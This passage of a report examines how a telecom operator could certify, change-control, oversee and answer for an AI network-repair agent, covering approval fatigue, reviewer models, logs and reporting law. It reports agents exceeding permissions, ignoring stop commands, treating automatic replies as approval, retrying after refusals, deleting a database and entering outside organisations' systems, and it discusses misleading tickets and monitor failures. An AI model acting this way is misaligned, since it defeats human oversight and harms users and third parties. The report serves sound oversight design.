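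AIUC-1 comes closer to what the hospital wants to know. It is a private scheme, designed for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines certification with insurance. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails has a reason to test it properly. But insurance does not cover every risk, such as a region losing its emergency calls. According to Nannini and colleagues, traditional insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and specialist insurers cover only narrow risks that they can calculate. Outside testing is also still unusual. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 10 percent of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

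Timing limits all three schemes. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. If the laboratory updates its model every quarter, the operator can run three or four versions between checks. A hospital that receives a certificate should therefore look for the scope, the date of the last test and the model version. Without the model version, the hospital cannot tell whether the assessor tested the agent now in use.

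### Evidence that updates every night

One answer to outdated certificates is to collect evidence continuously, in a form that a program can check. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a common format for describing security controls and the results of checking them. The regional operator could run a program every night to confirm that each router command had a decision from the policy service, that the agent ran on an approved model version and that its notes matched the reviewed file. The regulator could run the same program on the same records.

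Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system of this kind, in which a component inside protected hardware blocks forbidden commands while the model is still writing them and logs each decision in OSCAL format. Sharma multiplies an agent's rate of action by the delay before a new rule takes effect to count the actions taken under the outdated rule. At 20 changes a night, the repair agent would make 280 such changes during a 14-day delay. Sharma calls all of these actions unsafe, which overstates the danger because most would also have been allowed under the new rule. The paper also gives a typical delay of 14 to 30 days without measuring it.

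Sharma checked the design with software that explores every state a simplified model of the system can reach. It found 324 distinct states and no forbidden action in any of them. This result is good evidence that the design's rules do not contradict each other, but the check did not test a working system.

The paper acknowledges a more important limit, which is that a harmful command in the permitted form will go through and the log will show "a clean compliance record". The customer who uses a ticket to slow down his district would leave such a record at the regional operator. Continuous evidence shows whether the safeguards were working last night, which an annual audit cannot show, but it does not show whether they are the right safeguards.

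### Treating a model update as a configuration change

Network companies already have a procedure for changes that might break something. Control CM-3 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change need control, review each proposal for its effect on security, record the decision, make only approved changes and check that people follow the procedure. If the operator puts the model version on the list of controlled items, a model update needs the same approval as new router software. The draft prEN 18282 counts standing instructions to a model as part of the model's configuration, so they belong on the list too.

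| Change | Substantial modification under the AI Act? | Treatment under change control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses a different permitted route for a familiar fault | No, if the provider assessed such choices | Normal monitoring |
| The laboratory replaces the model | Depends on whether the provider planned for it and the tests still pass | Replay of past faults, then a week in which the agent only makes suggestions |
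| An engineer accepts a new note | Unlikely for one note, possible for a year of them | Review of each note, and a replay with the whole file every quarter |
| Someone gives the agent a new goal | Yes, if the goal changes its purpose | Approval by engineers and lawyers |
| The operator adds the cooling tool | Almost certainly, unless the provider planned for it | New assessment before first use |

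The last two rows matter as much to the operator's lawyers as to its engineers, because under Article 25 an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk agent also becomes its provider.

In a replay, the operator runs the old and new models on 500 past faults and compares their commands. If the commands differ on 40 faults, an engineer who needs ten minutes for each can review them all in a working day. The operator should also run the old model twice, because its answers vary. If those two runs differ on 25 faults, the 40 differences between the models are less alarming. Even if the new model makes no serious mistake on the 500 faults, that only supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in about 170, so the replay can catch a clearly worse model but not a slightly worse one.

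The operator can only control changes it knows about, so it needs a contract, through the software firm, that requires the laboratory to give notice of updates and keep the old version running for, say, 60 days. A program can also send the model the same 50 test questions every day and raise an alarm if the answers suddenly shift. If the laboratory has to withdraw a version quickly for security reasons, the agent should go back to only making suggestions until the replay is complete, and the operator must have enough engineers to do the repairs.

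### An argument that others can attack

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The company states what it claims, why the claim should hold and which evidence supports each part, instead of passing a fixed test. The AI Act does not require a safety case, but a provider can include one in the technical documentation.

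For the repair agent, the main claim could be that none of its route changes will cut off an area's emergency calls for more than five minutes.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What makes the evidence outdated |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change routes only through the policy service | Attempts to reach the routers in other ways, all of which fail | A new login method or type of router |
| The policy service refuses changes that leave an area without a working route for emergency calls | A review of the program and a replay of past changes | New program code, or errors in the network map |
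| A test call follows every change, and the router restores the old route if the call fails | Repeated rehearsals on a spare router | New router software |
| Staff receive an alarm if any of these safeguards stops working | Unannounced drills | Changes to the alarm system or the staff |

None of the supporting claims depends on how the model behaves, so a new model does not invalidate this evidence. The test call and the restoration are conventional programs that do the same thing each time, and a spare router can run them every five minutes, completing 3,000 trials in less than 11 days. If the agent makes a change that blocks emergency calls once in 100 changes, and the restoration fails once in 1,000, calls stay blocked after about one change in 100,000. This estimate holds only if the two failures are independent, so the test call must not rely on the same map as the agent.

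The method cannot support every claim. If the operator also wants to claim that the agent chooses good repairs, it still needs trials, where drift and changed behaviour under test remain problems. In a safety case, the parts that protect lives need not depend on such claims.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants the conclusion to be true. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. An operator whose agent has worked well for a year could easily make the same assumption. To guard against this, the operator could pay an engineer from another network company to look for hazards that the argument leaves out, and give the hospital her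 objections along with its own answers.

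## Can human approval be relied on as a safeguard?

The permission table sends every port change, core router change and DNS restart to the duty engineer, so the operator relies on her to reject bad requests. In two experiments published in August 2026, people approved between 40 and 86 percent of the bad requests they saw. Approval can protect a network when requests are few and the engineer can see what each would do, but it is a poor way to screen everything an agent does.

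### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

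- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The article sets a stricter rule only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The duty on automation bias is also modest. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides the responsibility unevenly between provider and deployer. An engineer who is aware of the bias can still approve requests without reading them after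 handling hundreds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. They recommend approval gates, where the agent must stop until a person authorises the next action, for steps such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Under this guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, after rating each by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

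This rule is needed because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask for approval. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps and answer permission pop-ups themselves, and found that they granted access their tasks did not need. Instructing the agents to check whether the task required the permission reduced the unnecessary grants, but some models then also refused permissions they needed. A four-step checklist nearly eliminated the unnecessary grants but made the agents refuse many more necessary permissions.

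The approval also has to reach the policy service without passing through the agent, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission in AISI's tests. The service should accept an approval only from the engineer's own login, and each approval should cover one exact command and expire after a few minutes. The exact command matters because the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that research on "approval laundering" has shown this.

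A stop button must also work independently of the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 agents, names two browser agents that give users no way to intervene once the agent has started. At the regional operator, the button should make the policy service refuse all further commands and reverse any router change that nobody has confirmed. Switching off the agent alone could leave a repair half finished and a port closed.

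### Two older arguments

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate agreed that humans should keep control, but *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes how they disagreed about what makes control meaningful. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

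*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can perfectly follow the reasons closest to an action and still fail the more distant ones. If an engineer approves moving a town's traffic and the agent moves it, the agent has followed her immediate intention. If the move also blocks the town's emergency calls, the agent has defeated the purpose of her work.

By these conditions, clicking "approve" is neither sufficient nor necessary. An engineer's approval of a command she does not understand does not satisfy the tracing condition. An agent that stays within limits set by someone who understands both it and the network could meet both conditions without asking for her approval. The theory sets no threshold for how closely the agent's behaviour must follow people's reasons, so an operator cannot use it as a pass-or-fail test.

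*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the main irony in Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983): the more an automated system does, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness she needs when it fails. The repair agent would take the routine faults, so the engineer would get only the ones it could not solve and would have less and less practice. The paper argues that overseeing agents likewise "degrades the overseer" and that current products make this worse. It is a position paper, and much of the evidence on skills that it cites comes from other kinds of tasks, such as writing essays with a language model.

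### How often people approve

The largest controlled test comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A separate AI model that checked the same commands blocked 89 percent of them.

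Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that model. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so an engineer whose own network was at risk would probably do better than 13.6 percent. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during the session, because they were just as low at the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

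In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. People may also reject plans partly as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that they judge more carefully when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve.

Yan's experiment supports this. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6 percent of the time. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants were much better at stopping actions that looked risky. Only 7 of the 34 approved a public post revealing that the user was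 travelling, while 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what the script contains. Some reports had both problems.

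Two studies of software projects followed reviewers over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents were also updated, and the study had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If that code improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady trend in approvals, but it did not find the decline in the language of comments that habit might be expected to cause.

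Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of the agent's turns, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, noting that the experienced users "don't intervene much more often". *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses independent records, found interruptions in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns and more frequent corrections after the agent had finished.

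Developers can correct an agent's code after it is written, because the code usually isn't used until somebody releases it. A router carries out a command at once, so correcting the repair agent afterwards works only if the change is easy to reverse.

### Six hundred requests in a shift

Suppose the repair agent handles 20 faults in an eight-hour night shift and uses its tools 30 times for each. If the engineer must approve every use, she receives 600 requests and has 48 seconds for each, without a break. To judge a route change properly, she has to open the network map, check the second link and look for planned works. If each request takes three minutes, all 600 take 30 hours, the work of nearly four people. Even at 48 seconds each, the approvals add 24 minutes to every repair, about half the time the agent was meant to save.

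Asking a reviewer to approve more requests can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a hypothetical reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. The second is more likely to approve a malicious request. Anthropic's figures show how large the effect might be. Suppose a single dangerous command is equally likely to be anywhere among the 600 requests. If the engineer has a 17 percent chance of catching it among the first 50 and a 5 percent chance if it comes later, her overall chance of catching it is 6 percent.

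The operator can instead send the engineer only the actions that are irreversible or affect many people. Of the 600 requests, 520 might only read data, 60 might add notes or send messages, and 20 might change something. Fourteen of those changes might fall within the limits of the permission table, which leaves six for her to review. She could do this in one hour of her shift, at ten minutes each.

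Anthropic's usage data suggest that six is a realistic number. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which would be about five of the 600. This is only a rough guide, because the company used its own model to classify the calls and about half of them came from software engineering. Irreversibility is also too narrow a test for a network, because the engineer can repeat a DNS restart within minutes, but a failed one affects all 200,000 customers.

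This selection has two drawbacks. Nobody sees the other fourteen changes before they happen, including the move to a backup link that a contractor will cut at three. The engineer also faces the problem Bainbridge described, because she gets six difficult decisions a night and hardly ever repairs an ordinary fault. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their practical skills. The operator could have the engineer repair two of the 20 faults by hand every night, choosing faults that only slow the service down. The agent would still repair those that cut it off, so her practice would not prolong an outage.

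Even if the engineer receives only six approval requests, her approval is not a reliable safeguard if she cannot tell what they would do. A request that reads "Set preference 80 on router 214" is easy to approve without understanding it. A conventional program could use the network map and the works calendar to explain that the change would move 4,000 households and a clinic to a link that has 55 percent spare capacity but that a contractor will cut at 03:00. The agent should not write this explanation, because a ticket that has misled the agent could then mislead the engineer too.

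The request should also list recent changes nearby. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose the engineer approves closing a town's main link while a technician replaces a part. An hour later, her colleague on the next shift approves restarting the router at the end of the backup link. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they cut off the town.

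An operator can measure whether its engineers check the agent's requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how many requests people reject, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. If an engineer received one planted request a night for 60 nights and caught 50, her catch rate would be 83 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 91 percent. Knowing about the tests would probably make her more careful than usual, so the operator would have to keep running them for the figure to remain accurate.

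### What can replace approval

Other safeguards can cover the changes that the engineer does not see, and some of those she does.

| Substitute | What it does for the repair agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rollback | The router restores the old route unless a test confirms the new one | The test misses the harm, or the harm happens within minutes |
| Delayed execution | A deletion waits so that someone can object | The repair is urgent, or nobody looks |
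| Rate limit | The agent can move only so many customers an hour | A large outage needs many changes quickly |
| Two-person approval | A second engineer must agree | Both are tired, or each relies on the other |
| Second agent as reviewer | Another model checks every request within seconds | Both models make the same mistake |

Automatic rollback suits route changes best, because the operator can judge what a change did instead of predicting it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, using software that rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. Rollback still comes too late for an emergency call that has already failed.

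A delay does no harm when the agent wants to delete old configuration files, and Railway's 48 hours would be fine. But if a fault has cut off 4,000 customers, a ten-minute delay adds about 670 customer-hours of outage, a fifth of the outage time the agent saves by acting faster than the engineer. The delay also helps only if someone reads the notice, and a person who receives many notices will stop reading them, just as she stops reading approval requests.

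A rate limit works even when nobody is paying attention. But under the policy service's limit of 10,000 customers an hour, the agent would need four hours to reroute 40,000 customers after a major failure, so the engineer must be able to raise the limit. Raising it is still an approval, but she makes one decision about the whole outage instead of dozens about individual routers.

Two-person approval works well only if each person is already a reasonably good judge. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands together catch about 25 percent. Two who each catch 60 percent together catch 84 percent. In practice, pairs would catch less because both people read the same screen. The regional operator has one engineer on duty at night and would have to wake a second, so it should reserve this safeguard for changes to the core routers.

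In Anthropic's experiment, a second agent reviewed commands without any effect of fatigue, as its block rate did not change with session length. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of them. Adding a person like these testers to every request would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

A model that reviews an agent's actions can share the agent's mistakes, however. *SEAM* (2026) measured this in models that operate a computer through its screen. Each model received the same harmful tasks twice, once to carry out and once only to say whether to stop or proceed. In the most cautious of five set-ups, the model as reviewer would have let through 2.7 percent of all the harmful tasks, but 11.5 percent of those it had carried out. In the least cautious set-up, the figures were 38 and 47 percent. An operator that tests its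 reviewing model on a general collection of bad commands will therefore overestimate how many of its own agent's mistakes the model will catch. The reviewer should be a different model from the agent.

The operator also has to decide what happens after the second agent finds a problem. In another group of Yan's experiment, a model flagged all seven unwanted actions and passed them to the participants, who approved 46 percent. Claude Code's checker blocks risky commands, but after three blocks in a row it returns to asking the user. The user then has to judge an agent that has just made three attempts the checker classified as dangerous. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the boundary. After three refusals, the repair agent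 should lose its right to change anything, and the engineer should take over the whole fault.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and a port change on a public network is high-stakes.

### Faults and attacks that outrun people

Some events happen too fast for human approval. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring. Suppose an attacker floods the regional operator's DNS servers with requests at three in the morning. If the duty engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, an approval gate delays the agent's response by at least ten minutes. A better screen would not shorten this delay, nor would adding a second engineer, who would also be asleep.

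People can, however, make the decision earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes this for autonomous weapons, which may act too fast for a person to judge each step. Commanders would issue "advance control directives" before they deploy the weapon. The operator could write a similar rule that lets the agent block any address sending a thousand times the normal number of DNS requests. Each block would last 15 minutes, and the agent could block up to 200 addresses at a time. It could never block the hospital, the water company or the emergency call centre. The engineer would review the blocks in the morning. Whoever signed the rule would have made the decision, which matters when the company later asks who was at fault.

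Limits like these work when a program outside the model enforces them. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, counted no unpermitted transfers among 69,297 with such a program in place. The program denied only 187 of the 25,640 calls it evaluated, so nearly all went through without a person's involvement. But a payment has an amount and a recipient that a program can check, whereas whether a route change is wise can depend on a contractor's schedule. Limits set in advance therefore satisfy the tracking condition only for the reasons the people who set them thought of.

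People who write rules in advance may also avoid deciding. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. After statistical adjustment, the share of unwanted activity this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them at the time.

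The participants were members of the public in a session of about 11 minutes, whereas a network company can spend weeks testing its rules on past faults. The regional operator has nevertheless done much the same thing. Five rows of its permission table cover actions that change the network or restart a service, and three of them leave the decision to the duty engineer. For each of these three, the operator should decide in advance what happens if she does not answer within five minutes. An unanswered request to change a port should lapse, because a wrong change cuts people off. If DNS has already failed for every customer, the agent should go ahead and restart one server once, since that can hardly make matters worse.

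## Who answers for an agent's actions, and what must be recorded and reported?

Suppose the regional operator has adopted the permission table, but its routers cannot yet undo a change that nobody confirms. At 02:10, the main link to a town starts losing data. The agent asks to switch off that link's port and says that the second link is carrying the traffic. The duty engineer approves at 02:14. But the second link has been down since the previous afternoon, so 4,000 households, the clinic and the town's mobile masts lose all service until 05:40. A resident has a heart attack, his family cannot call an ambulance for forty minutes, and the delay leaves him with permanent heart damage.

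Investigators later find three possible causes. A customer had written in a ticket that an engineer had already moved everyone to the second link, the network map still showed that link as working, and the AI laboratory had replaced the model nine days earlier. EU law divides responsibility for the outage among three companies and puts almost none on the engineer, although she is the only person named in the log.

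### What each party owes

Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act regulates the model separately from the finished agent. The laboratory and the software firm therefore have different duties, even though both their products contributed to the same wrong request.

| Party | NIS2 | AI Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Usually no duty for this outage | Must document the model for the software firm; a model with "systemic risk" brings a duty to report serious incidents | Liable if the model was a defective component |
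| Software firm | Usually none, unless it runs the agent as a managed service | If the agent is high-risk, must assess it, investigate serious incidents and report them | Liable for a defective agent without proof of negligence |
| Operator | Must secure its services, report the outage and, where appropriate, inform customers | If the agent is high-risk, must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs and alert the firm | Liable only if it substantially modified the agent |
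| Duty engineer | None of her own | None of her own | None |

The operator has the broadest duties, because NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on a service, whatever the cause, and it cannot transfer these duties to the software firm by contract. The directive also requires senior managers to approve and supervise security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. A director who approved the agent without asking what it could switch off is therefore more exposed to liability under NIS2 than the engineer who started it.

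The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 is the most useful of the three to the injured resident. It treats software as a product, so he can claim for his injury by showing that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He does not have to show that anyone was careless. The clinic cannot use the directive to claim for lost income, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes purely financial losses. Such claims depend on contracts and national law.

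Two rules help the resident. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The software firm cannot reduce its liability to him by pointing out that the engineer approved the request, though it may try to recover part of the compensation from the operator.

However, the directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The operator bought its agent earlier, so the 1985 directive probably applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. The same agent bought in January 2027 would fall under the new rules.

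It is also unclear when a single wrong request amounts to a defect. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. The firm could argue that its agent makes fewer mistakes than engineers do, and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The resident could reply that a tool that closes ports should check the other link first, whatever its average record. The resident's argument seems stronger, because the firm could have built that specific check.

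### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns its behaviour, its maker can no longer predict it, so blaming the maker seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

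The closed port fits this argument only partly. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would make this request on this night. But the software firm, the laboratory and the operator all knew that language models sometimes make false statements, and the operator could have had a program check the second link before any port closed. People blame a dog's owner for leaving the gate open even if the owner could not have predicted which visitor the dog would bite. The gap exists only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of failure, or where nobody could have prevented it at a sensible cost.

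Product liability fills much of the remaining gap because it compensates people without finding anyone at fault. However, unless a member state has decided otherwise, a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be weak here, since misleading text in tickets is a well-known risk. The resident may also want an explanation from someone who could have prevented the outage, and paying compensation does not oblige anyone to give one.

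The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified nearly the opposite problem, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

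The duty engineer is in this position. A reviewer who starts with the log finds her approval and no other human decision. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have known at 02:14. If her screen showed only the agent's explanation, she would have had to query the router herself to learn that the second link had no signal, because the network map was also wrong. If a conventional program displayed "second link: no signal since 16:20" above the button and she approved within three seconds, some of the blame is hers. The number of requests she had already handled that night would still matter, because people who approve many requests check them less carefully.

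Of the two ideas, the moral crumple zone describes the more likely injustice. Three companies with legal departments can each show that another party contributed, while the engineer has only her memory of what was on the screen. The operator can protect her by storing exactly what the screen displayed, though that record would also count against her if she had ignored a clear warning.

### The record behind one command

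The agent's current logs show that the port closed, but not which of the three possible causes was responsible. An investigator needs six things to reconstruct the action.

| Item | What to keep | Which system writes it | What it shows about the closed port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal, the standing instructions, the alarm and the model version | The program that starts each job | The new model was in use |
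| Data read | The tickets, map entries and device readings the model received | The proxy between the agent and its tools | The agent never checked the second link itself |
| Tool call | The exact command, including any that the policy service refused | The policy service | The agent asked once and met no refusal |
| Credential | The certificate, its expiry time and any engineer's identity attached | The service that issues certificates | Nobody had stolen the agent's identity |
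| Approval | The text on the engineer's screen, her login and the time she took | The approval system | She saw only the agent's explanation |
| Result | The router's reply and the traffic measurements afterwards | The router and the monitoring system | Traffic fell to zero at 02:14 |

The agent must not be able to write to any of these records. They should be kept on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes, and the engineers who maintain the agent should not be able to delete entries. Each entry can contain a hash of the one before it, so that checking the hashes reveals a missing or altered entry. An intruder who controlled the whole machine could recalculate every hash, so the operator should send the latest hash each day to an outsider, such as its auditor.

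The clocks on these systems must agree as well. If the router's clock runs 30 seconds slow, its log may show the port closing before the engineer approved the request, and an investigator might conclude that the agent acted without permission.

Operators also need to keep records long enough to defend themselves in court. The AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. A US reporting rule now in preparation would require companies to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue. An operator that deletes everything after six months could therefore lose evidence it needs. When it reports an outage, it should immediately set aside the related records. It can still delete routine records on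 the schedule that protects customers' privacy.

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that poor records can also lead a company to shut down much more than it needs to after an incident. Established methods of detecting incidents do not handle AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, so the company may be unable to tell how far the incident reaches. If the regional operator cannot tell whether the ticket or the new model caused the outage, it has to switch the agent off for every router, and repairs will take longer across the whole region.

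### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

If asked why it closed the port, the agent will give a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer afterwards from whatever text it receives and has no access to the calculation that led to the request. If the job's history contains the customer's false statement, the explanation will probably repeat it as fact. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) advises companies to treat an agent's account as a claim, not as evidence. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor and so has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound.

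Text that the model wrote before the command is more useful, but it isn't proof either. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes described a reply as probably automatic and then treated it as permission. Explanations written by other agents can be unreliable for the same reasons. According to National Law Review, US agencies therefore recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from a different family.

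An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The agent's answers vary, so a single rerun would show little, but an investigator who has the complete input can rerun the agent many times on a copy of the system. Suppose the agent asks to close the port in 38 of 100 runs with the original input, and in 4 of 100 runs after the investigator removes the customer's sentence. If the sentence never made the request less likely, it caused about 89 percent of such requests (34 of every 38). If the model used before the update gives similar results, the update probably wasn't the cause.

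This test works only if the operator stored the input and the laboratory kept the model version. It also checks the causes one at a time. If correcting the network map also reduces the requests to almost none, the failure required both errors, and the operator shares responsibility because it left the map out of date.

### Three reporting clocks

Several authorities may want to know about the outage, but the deadlines differ and apply to different companies.

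| | NIS2, Article 23 | AI Act, Article 73 | US reporting law (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The operator | The provider of a high-risk system | Covered infrastructure companies |
| First report | 24 hours after becoming aware | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred |
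| Later reports | Fuller notice at 72 hours, final report one month after that notice | The first report may be incomplete | Supplements when there is new information |
| Status | In force through national law | Attaches to high-risk duties, which start in December 2027 for this kind of agent | Not in force |

In the example, the clinic calls the operator at 02:50 on Tuesday, so the NIS2 early warning is due by 02:50 on Wednesday and the fuller notice by 02:50 on Friday. The early warning must state whether the operator suspects a malicious act. By then it may know about the customer's sentence but not whether he wrote it in good faith. It should report the suspicion and use the later reports to correct it if necessary.

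The AI Act's two-day reporting deadline covers a disruption only if it is "irreversible", although lawmakers seem to have written the deadline with network outages in mind. Service to the town returned at 05:40, so the software firm could argue that the disruption was reversible. It would then have 15 days to report the resident's injury, or ten if he had died. A shorter deadline for disruption makes sense only if authorities can still do something about it, so a reversible outage that is still going on deserves the faster report.

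Article 73 also bars the firm from altering the agent in ways that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. An operator that wants a quick fix should therefore first copy the model version, notes and settings.

The reporting deadlines in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) are not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Companies would have 72 hours to report a cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

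It is unclear whether CIRCIA would cover an outage like this one. The law firm's summary defines an incident as something that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". The agent had the operator's authority to ask, and the engineer had authority to approve. An American operator might therefore conclude that the outage was a mistake it need not report, unless the customer had planted the false sentence on purpose. NIS2 avoids this dispute because the duty to report does not depend on the cause. This suits incidents involving agents better, since their cause may take weeks to establish.

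### Medicare and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of at least two outside organisations while the company was training or testing its models. These were Hugging Face and Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, where the agents entered the Medicare statistics portal. Both cases show how late a developer can learn what its agents have done.

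| Step | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains access | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI finds out | By 12 August | 18 to 19 July |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | About 20 July |
| First public statement | Late September, by the Australian prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

The Australian dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The Hugging Face dates come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai based partly on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 July.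 OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

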